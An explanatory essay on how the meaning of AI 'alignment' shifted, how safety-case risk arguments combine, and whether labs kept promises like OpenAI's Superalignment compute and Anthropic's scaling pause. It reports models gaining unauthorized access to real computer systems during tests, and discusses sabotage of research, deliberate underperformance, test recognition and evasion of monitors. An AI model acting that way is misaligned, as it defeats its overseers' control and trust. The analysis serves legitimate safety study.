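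The rise of deep learning changed MIRI's plans. AI was improving too quickly for anyone to settle the details of CEV in time, and the successful methods produced systems that were much harder to analyse, predict and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. Bensinger says MIRI still saw some version of CEV as the ultimate goal, but the first powerful AI would have the smaller job of stopping other AIs from destroying the world a few months later.

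The stated target also became narrower. In December 2014, MIRI called an AI aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. In July 2016, a new agenda focused more on machine learning used "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators". An AI could meet the 2016 wording while serving operators whose interests harmed everyone else.

MIRI also wanted an example that contained the main technical obstacles and almost no moral philosophy, so it chose the task of using an AI to produce two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, without anything weird or disruptive happening in the process. Nobody needs a theory of ethics to recognize success. But building a strawberry cell by cell would take technology far beyond anything people have, and an AI able to invent it could probably invent terrible weapons as well. The task therefore tests whether people can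 get a dangerous AI to do one specific thing and nothing else. Bensinger uses "strawberry problem" alignment to mean the ability to do this for pivotal acts, the few tasks that would end the period of acute danger.

Soares skimmed the account and said that it didn't quite match his recollections or divide the subject as he now would, though it was maybe better than nothing. The wording of dated texts supports its broad outline, as does Christiano's memory that Bensinger offered him "alignment" as a name for getting an AI to serve its builders. But an Arbital entry dated 2015, in which Yudkowsky defined alignment by good outcomes in the real world, still had that definition in January 2017. MIRI's researchers were therefore using a broad and a narrow meaning at the same time, and the texts alone don't show why they adopted the narrow one.

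Bensinger also admits that MIRI explained its plan badly. It described pivotal acts on Arbital but didn't try to popularize the idea, because the realistic ones were too far from what people would discuss in public. He thinks this left many people with only a vague idea of what alignment research was for, so they treated it as good in itself. This may partly explain the drift that Ngo describes, because people who learned the narrower goal without the plan behind it couldn't tell when research no longer served that plan.

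### Whether CEV was postponed or abandoned

According to an unsourced LessWrong wiki entry, Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after he published it in 2004. When a forum participant wrote that Yudkowsky had disavowed it, others objected, and the participant withdrew the claim. A longer wiki entry describes CEV only as too complicated to attempt with the first AI anyone builds. Yudkowsky has called it a "luxury" target for a first attempt, adding that he expected even strawberry alignment to be too hard. All of this is consistent with him postponing CEV and then losing hope of reaching it.

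In an exchange from about 2022, a defender of the staged plan argued for postponing CEV because early systems will have bugs and a rushed attempt might permanently lock in the wrong future. Getting CEV right would probably take decades of experience with powerful AI, so people need a period in which such AI exists but nobody can destroy the world with it. A pivotal act would create that period. If CEV then turned out to be easy, people could go ahead with it at once.

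His opponent doubted that the period would last. He argued that a small group that used AI to stop everyone else from building it would become a kind of world government, and would be tempted to use its power for other things. Controlling one kind of chip wouldn't work forever, he said, because people can compute in other ways. He wanted researchers to finish the theory of CEV now, with help from AI. The defender replied that persuasive arguments about CEV from an unaligned AI would not reassure him.

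Another critic more bluntly called an AI built for a pivotal act "a superintelligent weapon system". Bensinger answered that the acts he usually has in mind don't involve attacking anyone. In his brain-scanning example, AI would help copy human minds, which would then work out how to build an AI that follows CEV. But he also said he no longer thinks people should try to prevent extinction with aligned AI. He would rather have international agreements that ban dangerous AI while people find ways to enhance human intelligence.

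### The minimum of 2022

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carries out a pivotal task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He said he wasn't asking for proof, certainty, exact human values, or good answers to moral dilemmas, but he still asked for a justified belief that the AI would not kill everyone.

Taken literally, this minimum allows horrifying outcomes. An AI with a 49% chance of killing all eight billion people would meet it, and so would an AI certain to kill 900 million. Yudkowsky also wrote that if there are any survivors, "you solved alignment". By that standard, an AI certain to kill two billion people would count as a success despite failing to meet the minimum, so he was evidently not drafting a careful definition.

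He didn't need to be precise about the number because he thought almost all of the difficulty lay in getting the risk below near certainty. He believed anyone who managed that could probably reduce it to under 5% with slightly more effort. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a short post that adopts his threshold, compares this to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the errors are independent, an engineer could run the circuit about 13,500 times, take the majority answer, and be right about 99% of the time.

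Nobody could run an AI 13,500 times if it might kill everyone, and Yudkowsky's main reason for pessimism is that people get only one try. The comparison works better as a claim that whoever gets the risk down to a half must already understand most of the problem. This is plausible if the remaining risk comes from many small faults that more work would remove. But the risk might instead come from not knowing which of two theories of how the AI works is correct, one in which it is safe and one in which it kills everyone. More work on the design would then help little until someone found out which theory was correct.

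Some readers have treated the minimum as a definition. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, written by a reader, states in a heading that an AI is aligned if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky encouraged this by insisting that anyone who thought he was asking for more had misread him. But a surgeon may accept a 50% risk of death for a patient who will otherwise certainly die, without thinking that half of all patients should die in surgery. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* describes safety as a stand-in for the real goal of using AI to produce nearly the best possible long-term outcomes. The 2022 figure is therefore best read as what Yudkowsky would accept in an emergency.

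The figure also applies only to an AI strong enough for a pivotal act. *AGI Ruin* points out that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop a less careful company from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficient act is to burn every GPU, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and says it slightly overstates the power required. He also believes no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to matter. A developer who shows that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe may have shown a risk much lower than 50%, but hasn't met Yudkowsky's minimum.

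### Why his pessimism grew as he asked for less

Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI was achievable when he was asking for much more, and he despaired once he was asking only for survivors. These positions are consistent, because his minimum is what he would accept and his pessimism is a forecast of whether anyone will reach it. If Bensinger's history is right, both changes happened because Yudkowsky came to believe that there was less time and that the systems were harder to aim. That gave him reason to ask for less and to doubt that people would achieve even that.

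Narrowing the goal didn't help much, because it left in place the parts of the problem that Yudkowsky found hardest. An AI that can perform a pivotal act can also kill everyone, whether its makers want it to copy a strawberry or bring about humanity's considered wishes. They can't train it by letting it try to kill them and then correcting it, so they have to train weaker systems and hope that what those systems learn still holds at a level of capability where a mistake is fatal.

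Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only at that level, such as an AI deliberately looking more aligned than it is. He reasons that if this problem is about average in how early it appears, roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear after it, when people can no longer trust what they observe. He admits that the assumption about timing is a guess, but even a much smaller share would be serious.

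He doesn't think the problem is impossible. He wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the methods that really work would turn out to be simple. He thinks people will run out of time and safe attempts before they find those methods. Someone who expects slower progress or more reliable warning signs could therefore accept the same minimum and be far more hopeful.

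### What the narrower targets leave out

Bensinger proposed accepting that "alignment" has three overlapping meanings: intent alignment, strawberry alignment and CEV. They differ most on four matters.

| Meaning | Whose values count | Moral error | Misuse by the operator | More capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | The operator's | Left out | Left out | Not specified |
| Strawberry alignment | Those of whoever chooses the task | Mostly avoided, since the task needs little moral judgment | Left out | Only the system that does the task |
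| CEV | Everyone's, combined | The AI works out what people would want if they thought better | No operator gives the orders | Any superintelligence that follows it |

MIRI postponed the question of whose values should count, but others have proposed ways to answer it with AI. In 2023, Jan Leike suggested recording groups of people as they deliberate about questions of value, training a language model on the recordings, and having it simulate similar deliberations about new questions. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two AI safety researchers, had proposed a simulated parliament in which different moral views bargain. In practice, companies write the rules, as Anthropic does in the "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI does in its "Model Spec". These documents give a working answer for current products, but nobody chose the companies to decide on humanity's behalf. *A problem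 with the most recently published version of CEV* argues that the question is urgent and neglected, because an AI that successfully pursues a badly chosen target could cause suffering on an enormous scale. Better methods for making an AI pursue its target would make that outcome more likely.

Researchers also postponed the problem of moral error, hoping that people would have time and better tools for thinking. Wei Dai doubts that people will use such time well, and finds how most of them form their moral views "scary". In one discussion, someone predicted that people with aligned AIs would mostly spend the benefits on themselves, as they now do with most of their income. Dai worried more about honest mistakes in morals, philosophy and strategy.

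A narrower target can also protect people from an AI's moral errors. A writer who wants Anthropic's constitution to put more weight on accepting correction imagined an assistant, trained never to produce erotica, that becomes a superintelligence, concludes that human sexuality is wrong, and alters people's bodies to remove it. If the AI let people correct it, they would have a chance to stop this. A critic replied that such an AI must also avoid manipulating the people who correct it, and that for a very powerful AI, defining manipulation might be as hard as teaching it morality. The writer agreed that this would be difficult for an AI with unlimited power, but thought that "obey legitimate commands and don't resist retraining" was simple enough for current models. If he is right, obedience is a good temporary target, but someone has to notice when it is no longer enough.

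People left misuse by the operator for others to solve, rather than postponing it. One researcher defines AI safety as covering only accidents, so if an evil person deliberately used an AI to kill everyone, he would still count it as a safety success. He admits that this sounds odd, but points out that nuclear weapons safety doesn't cover an authorized launch either. He considers deliberate misuse a real problem that belongs to a different subject. Developers claim to handle part of it by training models to refuse harmful requests. This restrains their customers, at least until someone retrains a freely available model to remove the refusals, but not a company or government that controls the training. Bensinger acknowledges that anyone able to align an AI well enough for a pivotal act could also use it to do terrible things.

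The narrower goal leaves out safety at higher levels of capability, which is the omission closest to the original danger. Carlsmith would leave much of that work to safe superintelligent helpers, and Marks would leave much of it to each generation of AI, which would help people prepare the next. The defender of postponing CEV had a similar plan, in which people use only as much capability as they can align and then use it to improve alignment. In Yudkowsky's version, however, a pivotal act first removes the pressure from rivals, so that people can wait if the next step looks unsafe. A company that relies on its models to align their successors also postpones the work, but it doesn't gain the time to do it. Unless governments or rival companies agree to slow down, the company may have to take the next step before it is ready.

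### Whether "alignment" should keep its broad meaning

Dai has argued that "alignment" should keep its broad meaning, partly because that meaning came first. He cited the 2015 Arbital entry and a document in which Christiano himself had defined alignment as building AI that would "robustly advance human interests". Christiano first thought the Arbital entry came after his own narrower use. He later accepted that he had misread the date, but still denied that the early meaning was clearly broad, because a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky seemed to be entirely about giving AIs the right goals. He added that anyone who defines alignment as broadly as the entry does can't complain when others use the word for almost anything.

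Dai also had a practical reason, which was to remind AI companies that their obligations go beyond building systems that do what people want. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky has a related fear about how idealistic young researchers would interpret the narrow meaning. They might conclude that serious people only work on making AI useful to the powerful, and that anyone who wants AI to be good for the world should look elsewhere.

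*The problem with the word alignment* makes the opposite case. It lists six problems that different people call "the alignment problem":

- preventing takeover by AI agents that develop goals of their own
- making AI reasoning intelligible to people
- making AI good at solving problems as its users or designers specify them
- protecting people's ability to act for themselves
- teaching AI agents a human utility function
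- making sure that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society

A researcher could make excellent progress on the third and none on the first, which is hard to see when they share a name. The shared name can also suggest that work on an AI's intentions is the only way to prevent extinction, though agreements between governments might do as much. One critic of the broad usage argued that a moderate improvement in intent alignment might mainly increase demand for AI. He added that if everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, the world might end by noon, so even perfect obedience wouldn't guarantee safety.

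Separate names for the two problems are also older than Dai's argument suggests. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* traces its two categories to the early vocabulary of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, which distinguished "technical failures" of Friendly AI from "Friendliness content", the question of what a good AI should want. MIRI wanted to solve both problems.

For research, the case for separate names is stronger. Bensinger thinks people should say "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when the difference matters, and that somebody would need to invent a word for the broader idea if none existed. Dai's concern applies better to public claims. A company that says its model is "aligned" may mean that the model usually does what users ask and refuses some harmful requests, while the public may hear a promise about the future of humanity.

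Dai has since said that he seems to have lost the argument, and now uses "AI safety" for the broad project. That term has also changed meaning. Participants in the discussion recalled that it once meant preventing human extinction, at least within their community, but that by the time it became popular, many people thought it was about self-driving cars.

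## How much confidence an acceptable-risk argument gives

When a company concludes that a model's remaining risk is acceptably low, outsiders can read its argument but usually can't repeat its tests. Their confidence should depend on which steps of the argument have evidence and how likely it is that one of them is wrong.

### How a safety case is built

The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim, for example that a system will not cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. They divide it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence a reader can check, such as a test result or a proof. They also state their assumptions and list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

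*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for a hypothetical AI that is slightly better than humans at research and that a company uses to study AI. One copy works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours on a problem that would take people a week or two. It then sends back a paper, and the company resets the data centre. The sketch deals mainly with the danger that this copy sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

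The company trains the AI through debates. One debater breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other says how probable each is. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a question simple enough for a simulated human judge to settle. If the rules are right, neither debater can gain by being dishonest.

The top claim is that the AI will not cause an unacceptable outcome. It rests on four others.

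| Claim | Main support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to debate about as well as it can | Further training brings little improvement | A guarantee that the AI is not holding back |
| An AI that debates this well gives wrong answers only rarely | A proof about the rules of debate, and trial debates with human judges | Evidence that the judges make few systematic errors, and that small changes in the debaters' estimates don't change the result |
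| Its error rate stays low in use | Training continues while the AI works | A method for settings where one mistake could be disastrous |
| Errors at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Evidence against slow, subtle sabotage and coordination between copies |

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their argument. An AI might deliberately avoid trying a strategy during training so that training never reinforces it. They don't know how to rule this out, and call it "a major gap". A dishonest debater might also win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a practical amount of time. They hope a new form of debate will prevent this, but this form works well only if small changes in the debaters' estimates don't change the outcome. They had no evidence for that assumption and left its box in the diagram blank.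 They expect good human judgment to be among the hardest things to secure, because shared biases don't cancel out over many debates as random mistakes do.

The fourth claim depends partly on how many bad actions the AI takes in a single run. Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad, and it needs ten bad actions to spoil a paper without anyone noticing. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of at least ten in one run is about one in nine million. But an AI that took ten bad actions in one run and none in the next nine would have the same average rate. The company therefore has to show that the AI can't save its bad actions for one run, and that separate runs can't work together.

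Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Even with better techniques, it would apply only in settings where a few mistakes do little damage, and they doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will meet that condition. They think an early system used for alignment research under careful conditions might still qualify.

The sketch is useful because a critic can point to the exact claim that fails. But it shares a weakness that Feakins and colleagues find in most alignment safety cases, which is that they mainly justify deployment after developers have built the system. Engineers in established industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

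### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (24 July 2026) rated the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions by the company's models as "very low", though higher than it was before Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The worry is that a model with access to important systems could secretly act against its makers and make a later catastrophe much more likely.

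The argument mostly compares Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already judged to be very low. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, showed no new worrying tendencies, and was not good enough at acting covertly to reduce confidence in the result. The Fable 5 finding had itself built on an assessment of Mythos Preview. Building on earlier assessments saves work, but a mistake in the first would carry over to all the later ones.

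Opus 5 did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no deliberate underperformance, malicious acts or long-term deception. It did find occasional attempts to get around restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked, which could still be almost 100 in a million. Anthropic's reassurance about these attempts depends on its judgment that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no hidden aim.

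The alignment section of the card gives no probability. When Anthropic introduced these documents with a pilot in 2025, it said it called them "risk reports" because it was not claiming to have reached any risk level set in advance. Readers could therefore take "very low" to mean one in a thousand or one in a million without contradicting the company.

Anthropic does use numbers for some other risks. For example, it would treat a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, if it could attribute the doubling to AI, as one sign that AI had dangerously sped up AI research. But a numerical threshold is only useful if the measurements behind it are reliable. Anthropic used to require that a model fail a set of research tasks before it could rule out dangerous research ability. It stopped relying on those tasks because Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two. According to Axios' *Anthropic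 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model for a similar reason.

Outsiders checked some of this work, though not always the part about alignment. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself, while the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's cyber abilities and did some alignment testing. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, read everything it had removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the February 2026 report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and found that the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

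Anthropic's August risk report raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), published on 1 September for two versions of one model, kept the new assessment. METR's tests agreed with the company's findings on automated research, which is a separate question from alignment risk. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use, so the higher rating did not by itself prevent a release.

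Anthropic said it changed the label because it had become less sure that it could rely on its arguments after several incidents in which models broke into real computer systems during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company still thought those arguments "likely" supported the label "very low".

The August report gives the fullest version of them. It lists eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code that later models could use, and a model's escape to outside computers. It argues that dangerous misalignment is unlikely, and that if it did occur, people would probably catch it before it caused a catastrophe. The most important premise is that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining the company's oversight. Many of the other claims treat the absence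 of detected sabotage as evidence that there was none, so if this premise is false, several parts of the argument fail together.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied a problem with any argument that a disaster is very unlikely. The argument gives the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. To get the actual probability, a reader also has to allow for the chance that it is not:

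P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a company argues that the risk from a model is one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk is 5% if it does. The first term of the sum is 0.000001 × 0.99, or about one in a million. The second is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. The total is about one in 2,000, roughly 500 times what the company claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

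The next table keeps the 5% and varies the other two figures.

| Risk if the argument is sound | 10% chance of a flaw | 1% chance of a flaw | 0.1% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 71 | 1 in 96 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 196 | 1 in 1,670 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 19,600 |
| Zero | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The last row shows what a proof of safety would offer. The risk is zero only if the proof is valid and describes the real system. If there is a 1% chance that either condition fails, the proof is hardly better than the one-in-a-million argument. A proof is more useful if it makes a flaw in the argument less likely, as it can when an AI rewrites itself thousands of times.

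Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful work goes wrong. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. This is a lower limit on serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, about 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. Neither figure transfers directly to AI, but someone who puts the chance of a flaw in a new kind of safety argument far below 1% should be able to say why.

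*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a much bolder claim, by a physicist who put the chance that a particle collider would create a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. He may have been right that there was no danger, but nobody can be that sure that the physics, the model and the arithmetic are all correct.

A flawed argument might have overestimated the risk, as Ord and colleagues accept for ordinary estimates. But when an argument puts the risk close to zero, correcting an error can barely lower the estimate and could raise it a lot. The same reasoning applies to extreme pessimism. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9%, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20% if it were. The overall risk is then about 92%.

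A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 1% chance of a flaw would both fail only once in 10,000 times. In the original example, the total risk would fall to about one in 170,000. But if half of each argument's chance of failure comes from a shared assumption, such as that the model can't hide its abilities, the total risk is about one in 4,000. Anthropic's argument has many parts, but it is probably closer to this second case because so many of them share one premise.

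The 5% is the risk of catastrophe if the argument has failed, and it depends heavily on what the model can do. If the model is so weak that a failed argument would lead to catastrophe only once in 10,000 times, the total risk in the original example falls to about one in 500,000. With a model powerful enough that failure would mean a 50% chance of catastrophe, the total is one in 200, even though the company might write exactly the same argument in both cases.

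A rough argument can therefore be good enough for a weak model, and developers who accept one have not necessarily become careless. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 used the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as a reason to think it couldn't undermine its own alignment assessment. But that reason will weaken as models become more reliable. If developers keep using the same kind of argument as their models improve, it will protect the public less, even though the stated standard stays the same.

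### What the 2026 incidents revealed

Incidents involving Anthropic's models give some idea of how often the assumptions in such arguments fail. On 30 July, six days after publishing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models could reach the internet because a test environment run by another organization was misconfigured. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

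In all four cases the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well those safeguards work for ordinary customers. None of the incidents caused a catastrophe, and a few break-ins can't refute the claim that catastrophe is very unlikely.

They do count against some of the premises. The debate sketch relies on an offline data centre, and people wrongly believed that the misconfigured environment was cut off from the internet. Ord and colleagues would call this an error in the model of the situation, and the rest of an argument can be flawless without correcting for it.

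The search for incidents was unreliable too. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, but its selection method missed some relevant transcripts. The company noticed this in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and then found another case of unauthorized access, from January 2026. The July scan had therefore found three of the four cases Anthropic now describes in its own assessment. A company that relies on having seen no sabotage needs to know how much its searches miss, and four cases are too few for a useful estimate.

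The January case involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was low enough, it didn't know that this early version had already broken into someone else's system. Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion anyway, because a break-in during a hacking test is different from secret sabotage of research. But it would have had to explain the case, and outsiders could have judged the explanation. Anthropic found the case only because it was preparing material for an outside reviewer, which is some evidence that such reviews can be useful even before they begin.

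OpenAI had its own incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The attack made Anthropic less confident in its claim that severe misalignment is unlikely unless someone trains a model to have it.

Some of the failures had nothing to do with a model's motives. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that an access route had stayed open for several weeks, and that for about two weeks it had given access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reported that the company had contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody had taken customer data or the model itself. Anthropic deserves credit for responding quickly, but any argument that relied on those filters was unsound during those two weeks.

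Anthropic had seen earlier warnings while developing Mythos Preview, when it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought they posed little danger with that model, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". In the first version of that assessment, Anthropic said it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. In a revised version, it claimed only an achievable path to "significant improvement" on at least the problems it had identified in that model, but kept its verdict of "very low" risk.

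The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, was moderately reassured, presuming that the company hadn't left out its worst mistakes. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it reported, but hadn't expected it to reveal them all. Other developers may have had similar failures without publishing them. A company that admits many errors can look worse than a rival that has admitted none, even if the rival's arguments are weaker.

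### Tests that a model can recognize

Even with perfect records, a company would have trouble interpreting good behaviour, because some models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic saw elevated levels of this awareness in Opus 5, though less than in some other recent models. It tried to make the tests realistic by using its own code and situations from real work, including some that gave the model good opportunities to undermine the company. Anthropic thought the model's awareness was unlikely to have changed the overall conclusion.

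Suppose that before testing, someone sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model passes the tests 99% of the time. If a misaligned model passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers that estimate to about 2%. If a misaligned model can recognize the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9%. These figures are invented, but they show that nearly all of the reassurance comes from the belief that a misaligned model would have failed.

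A well-behaved model may notice a test and carry on as usual, so awareness of a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently because of it. Monitoring during real work offers some protection against models that do, since a model then has less reason to suspect a test. But Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning, and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. As models get better at these things, monitoring that finds no problems will support less confidence than it does now.

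A record without disasters also gives only limited confidence. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card* that people who don't understand risk treat each year without a disaster as proof that the danger is falling, when it may be rising as models become more capable. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year, ten years without one would still be about 90% likely.

### Whether stronger cases can arrive in time

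Better methods could fill some of these gaps. Buhl and colleagues think that steady progress on debate is possible and that several independent arguments might together make a decent case even if each has flaws.

Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, estimates a less than 20% chance that a company will produce such a case before it uses AI that outperforms top human experts, assuming that this AI arrives within about four years. By "high-assurance" he means an argument that others can audit and that shows the risk to humanity's survival to be minimal.

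One of his reasons is that a company would have to protect its models from the most capable governments in the world. He thinks no company is likely to manage this within four years, especially without crippling its own work. Another is that a model might scheme, behaving well while secretly pursuing other goals. He expects known methods to give too little evidence to rule this out, and he thinks the alternatives are unlikely to reduce the risk enough in the time available. Competition makes both problems worse, because each extra precaution slows a company down.

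His argument depends on the timetable. If AI that powerful takes 20 years, researchers may have time to fill the blank boxes in the debate sketch. His argument also concerns only safety cases strong enough for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, so a developer could still make a good case for a weak model or a tightly restricted use. The 2026 findings don't settle whether he is right, because Anthropic did not present them as high-assurance cases. Its admission about rigour suggests that, in 2026, it was not yet ready to write such a case for a much stronger model.

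Greenblatt has also worried that writing safety cases could be bad for researchers' judgment, since they have to argue that a model is safe. An employee with that task may look harder for supporting evidence than for flaws, which makes the argument more likely to be wrong. A company could have a separate team attack the case, as Anthropic does with its internal Stress-Testing Team, or let outsiders do it. These checks help only if the company is willing to act on any serious flaw that reviewers find. Greenblatt expected that, without outside pressure, companies that could not make a high-assurance case would probably continue anyway.

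## Whether developers keep to the standards they state

Greenblatt's forecast is about what companies will do when their evidence falls short. OpenAI and Anthropic both made relevant public promises in 2023, and anyone can compare the wording with what happened afterwards.

A company can change what it promises without changing its view of what success requires. A firm that promises to cut its emissions to zero and later withdraws the promise has not changed what "zero emissions" means. It would have changed the meaning if it had kept the promise but stopped counting emissions from its lorries. The long argument over the word "alignment" was about meanings, which are hard to establish. Promises are easier to check because companies publish them with dates and version numbers.

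### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intent. This target was close to Christiano's intent alignment, but it covered systems far beyond any current model. OpenAI wrote that it had deliberately chosen the harder case of superintelligence. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then use huge amounts of computing power to align more capable systems step by step.

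In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI said that solving the problem would include producing evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community" that it was solved. This test was demanding because OpenAI would not be judging its own work. It was also vague, because members of that community disagree about a lot and OpenAI did not say how many of them it had to convince. If the team failed to reach a very high level of confidence, OpenAI hoped its findings would at least help people plan. It did not promise in the announcement to stop building more powerful models in that case.

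Leike soon described the task more modestly. He said he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and doubted that anyone did, but he thought people mainly needed to solve the easier problem of aligning the next generation of models. This fits the step-by-step plan, but a team could align the next model and still have no convincing argument about superintelligence.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, so nobody found out whether four years was realistic. The announcement had warned that success wasn't guaranteed, so missing the deadline would not have broken a promise. But OpenAI had also promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem over four years, and keeping that promise was within its control. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team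 never received anything close to this.

One of them said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. If OpenAI had provided 1% in each of the first three years, it would have owed the other 17% in the fourth, but the team was disbanded before then. A promise this vague attracts attention and researchers, but outsiders can hardly tell whether the company has broken it.

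By September 2026, OpenAI had published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post about a different kind of standard. A safety case covers particular systems and tolerates some risk, whereas the 2023 test covered any superintelligence and required evidence that the whole problem was solved. A good safety case for training one model would be a real achievement, but a smaller one than the solution OpenAI promised in 2023. If OpenAI presented it as that solution, it would have lowered its standard.

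### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, modeled on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stricter protections at each higher level. In bold type, the company wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect people from them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

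Some of the tests were specific. To find out whether a model was close to being able to copy itself and survive without human help, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as writing a simple computer worm. Each would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. This rule was cautious, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try would pass about 65% of the time. A model crossed the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. The tasks were placeholders, but an outsider could have understood what result would require Anthropic to act.

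Anthropic was much less specific about more dangerous models. For the fourth safety level, it suggested that it might require enough scientific progress to make an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. When it announced the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that this level might depend on solving open research problems, such as how to show from a model's internal workings that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Being able to show this is close to the theoretical understanding that MIRI had asked for in 2014. The company was supposed to pause if the research failed.

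Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The company also said it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary competition was not supposed to justify loosening them. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one too. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

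### The first three revisions

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0 replaced the fixed tests in October 2024 with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each dangerous threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. Signs that a model could copy itself would now lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter protections.

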